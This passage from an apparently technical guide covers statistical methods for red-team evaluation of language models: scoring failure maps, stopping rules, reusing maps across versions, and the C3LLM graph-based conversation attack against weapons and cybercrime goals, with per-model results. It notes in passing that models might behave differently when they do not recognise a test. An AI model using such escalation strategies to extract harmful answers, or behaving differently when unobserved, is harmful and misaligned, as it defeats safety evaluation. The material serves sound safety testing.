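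The log score of a prediction p̂ is log p̂ if the prompt fails and log(1 − p̂) if it passes. Suppose the constant prediction is 1%. If the map predicts 40% for a prompt that fails, it scores log(0.40/0.01), or 3.7, higher than the constant. If it predicts 0.2% for an isolated prompt that fails, it scores 1.6 lower. A single failure at a prediction of zero would give a score of minus infinity, so the team should set a minimum prediction, such as 0.1% for this model.

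The log score is better than squared error at detecting a useful map of rare failures. In the 1% pool, with 1,000 random probes, a map with every group's true average should beat the constant by about 2.6 standard errors on the log score but only 1.7 on squared error. At 10%, the expected lead on the log score is 4.8 standard errors with 500 probes. At 0.1%, it is only 1.2 even with 2,000 probes. Reaching two would take about 5,400 probes, more than the number of prompts in the pool, so a team testing a model that safe can't show that its map works.

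A separate calibration check tests whether prompts with a predicted failure rate of 40% fail about 40% of the time. About 20 of the 1,000 random prompts should come from the two bad groups, and about eight of those should fail. If only two fail, the map's predictions for those groups are almost certainly too high. The map predicts two failures among the other 980 prompts, but four could easily occur by chance even if the predictions were right, so the check provides little evidence about small risks.

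To choose which prompts to test, a team needs scores that rank them usefully, and those scores don't have to be calibrated. Calibration alone isn't enough, because if the average failure rate is 1%, predicting 1% for every prompt is well calibrated but doesn't rank them. Broadwater and Broadwater use their scores only to decide which prompts to test next, not to estimate individual failure rates.

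### When to stop trusting the map

The team can run the 1% plan in five rounds, each with 300 guided probes followed by 200 random ones. After scoring a round's predictions, it can add the random results to the map.

A reasonable rule is to compare total log scores after round three, when there are 600 random results, and again after round four. If the map scores no higher than the constant, the team makes its remaining guided probes random. Switching after round three adds 600 random probes, which lowers the standard error of the average from 0.31 to 0.25 points. If the map scores higher than the constant but not the nearest-neighbour average, the team should choose its guided probes with the nearest-neighbour average, which is simpler.

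In this pool, a map with the true group averages would fail the comparison after round three about 2% of the time, and one that predicted 40% for the wrong two groups would fail about 99% of the time. Real maps will fail at a rate somewhere in between, especially in the early rounds, when they have little data.

This rule doesn't require proof that the map is better. A team that wants proof can't rely on an ordinary significance test after every round, because testing five times at the 5% level produces a false alarm about 14% of the time. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the team checks it. Their main method needs scores with fixed limits. Squared error already has them, and the log score does too if predictions are kept between a minimum above 0 and a maximum below 1.

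Showing that one forecaster is better than another can take a lot of data, though. Choe and Ramdas compared the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. It took about 10,000 games to show clearly that the odds were better.

Moving probes also affects the error bars on the average, because the number of random probes now depends on the results. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval can then lose its coverage guarantee. The team can report the interval from the 1,000 random probes it had planned, or use a confidence sequence for the average. In Hsu and Shekhar's simulations, uniform random sampling was often competitive with more elaborate ways to choose questions, so returning probes to the random sample may lose little precision.

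### Reusing a map from an earlier version

When a developer releases a new version of a model, the old map can be a useful prior, but the new version may fail in different places. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted models' benchmark scores from 10% of the questions and the results of 30 earlier models in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

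| Method | New models similar to the earlier ones | New models much better than the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on earlier models' results | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The regression was the most accurate method when the new models were similar to the earlier ones, but it was three times worse than random sampling when they were much better. The corrected method, which works like the difference estimator, stayed accurate in both cases. A new developer reduced the regression's accuracy much less than a jump in performance did. When Bowyer and colleagues left one model family out of the earlier results and tested on it, the regression's error was still 1.9 points.

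Models in the same family don't necessarily fail in similar ways. In a test on school maths problems, Huang and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash could help predict each other's error rates to within one point. Predictions using Gemma 3 12B were off by more than ten points, although it belongs to the same family as the 27B model.

A cautious way to reuse a map is to fit

log-odds of new failure rate = a + b × log-odds of old estimate

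to random probes of the new version. The number a adjusts for a general improvement or decline, and b controls how much of the old pattern to keep. If b is zero, the old map has no influence. The team can then test the adjusted map on further random probes before it spends anything on guided ones.

New data are worth collecting even when there are plenty of old results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models and found that a few scores from the new model improved the predictions more than adding older models did.

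*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses earlier results to choose questions, but its error bars for the average failure rate are valid even if those results predict new failures poorly. This guarantee doesn't cover estimates for individual prompts.

According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), teams can often reuse task definitions and scoring procedures after an update, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence if the model has changed materially. For a red team, this means that the prompts, embeddings and graph can stay. The team should retest:

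- a new random sample, including prompts that used to pass;
- the known failures;
- the judge, on responses from the new version;
- attacks outside the pool.

The random sample matters even if the average hasn't changed, because an update can fix some prompts and break others. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about software tests and recommends comparing results test by test.

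If a known failure had an old rate of 40%, the team needs six probes without a failure to rule out an unchanged rate at 95% confidence. But the old rate may be an overestimate, because some prompts got onto the list through bad luck and would look better on any retest. Retesting the old version alongside the new one avoids this problem.

*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions, using a fixed set of prompts and a fresh set of a different kind. When responses are random, some outcomes change by chance. Two probes of a prompt with failure rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% for a prompt that fails 40% of the time. In the 1% pool, about 1% of prompts would change outcome even if the model stayed the same, so the team should subtract the drift between two runs of the old version from the measured drift.

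### Using the graph to generate conversations

A team can also use a similarity graph to define what to test, without assuming that neighbours fail alike. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, C3LLM, which generates random conversations from a graph of questions and puts a confidence interval on the chance that a conversation produces a catastrophic answer.

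The main tests cover 68 harmful goals, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. Other language models wrote milder questions on subjects related to each goal, and the researchers kept 100 per goal. The graph joins two questions if their cosine similarity is between 0.4 and 0.8. The upper limit excludes edges between near-duplicates, which would otherwise be the heaviest edges under a smoothness prior.

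Each conversation has five different questions, chosen in one of four ways:

- **Random:** any five questions, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak text in front.
- **Path:** each question is a neighbour of the one before.
- **Targeted path:** a path that ends with a question closely related to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** a path that tends to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

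Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations for each goal and method. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the Clopper-Pearson formula gave a 95% interval for each set of 50. The table shows the median lower and upper bounds, in percent, across the 40 cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random | Path | Targeted path | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |
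| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.0–7.1 |

The highest lower bound was above 70%, for DeepSeek-R1 with random questions. For the chemical and biological goals, the highest lower bound was 55.4%, for both DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large. Claude Sonnet 4's interval for those goals was 0.1–10.6% with every method.

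These intervals are valid because the conversations are independent draws from a stated distribution, like random probes from a pool. The graph affects only how likely each conversation is to be drawn. The results don't show whether following the graph finds more failures than ignoring it, because only the random method used jailbreak texts.

The certificate applies to one goal, one set of 100 questions and one way of choosing them. It doesn't cover an attacker who writes other questions, and it doesn't account for errors in GPT-4o's verdicts. The adaptive conversations also depend on the model's refusals, so different models face different questions. The certificate also doesn't show that a model would behave the same way if it didn't recognise the test.

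Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe, because the upper bound on the risk is 7.1% even with no catastrophic answers. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 368 conversations without a catastrophic answer, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,700, or 18,500 responses, for a single goal. The 500 attack probes in the worked budget would be enough for 100 conversations. If the team picked a new goal at random for each one and saw no catastrophic answers, it could conclude that the average risk across those goals, under that way of choosing questions, was below 3.6%.
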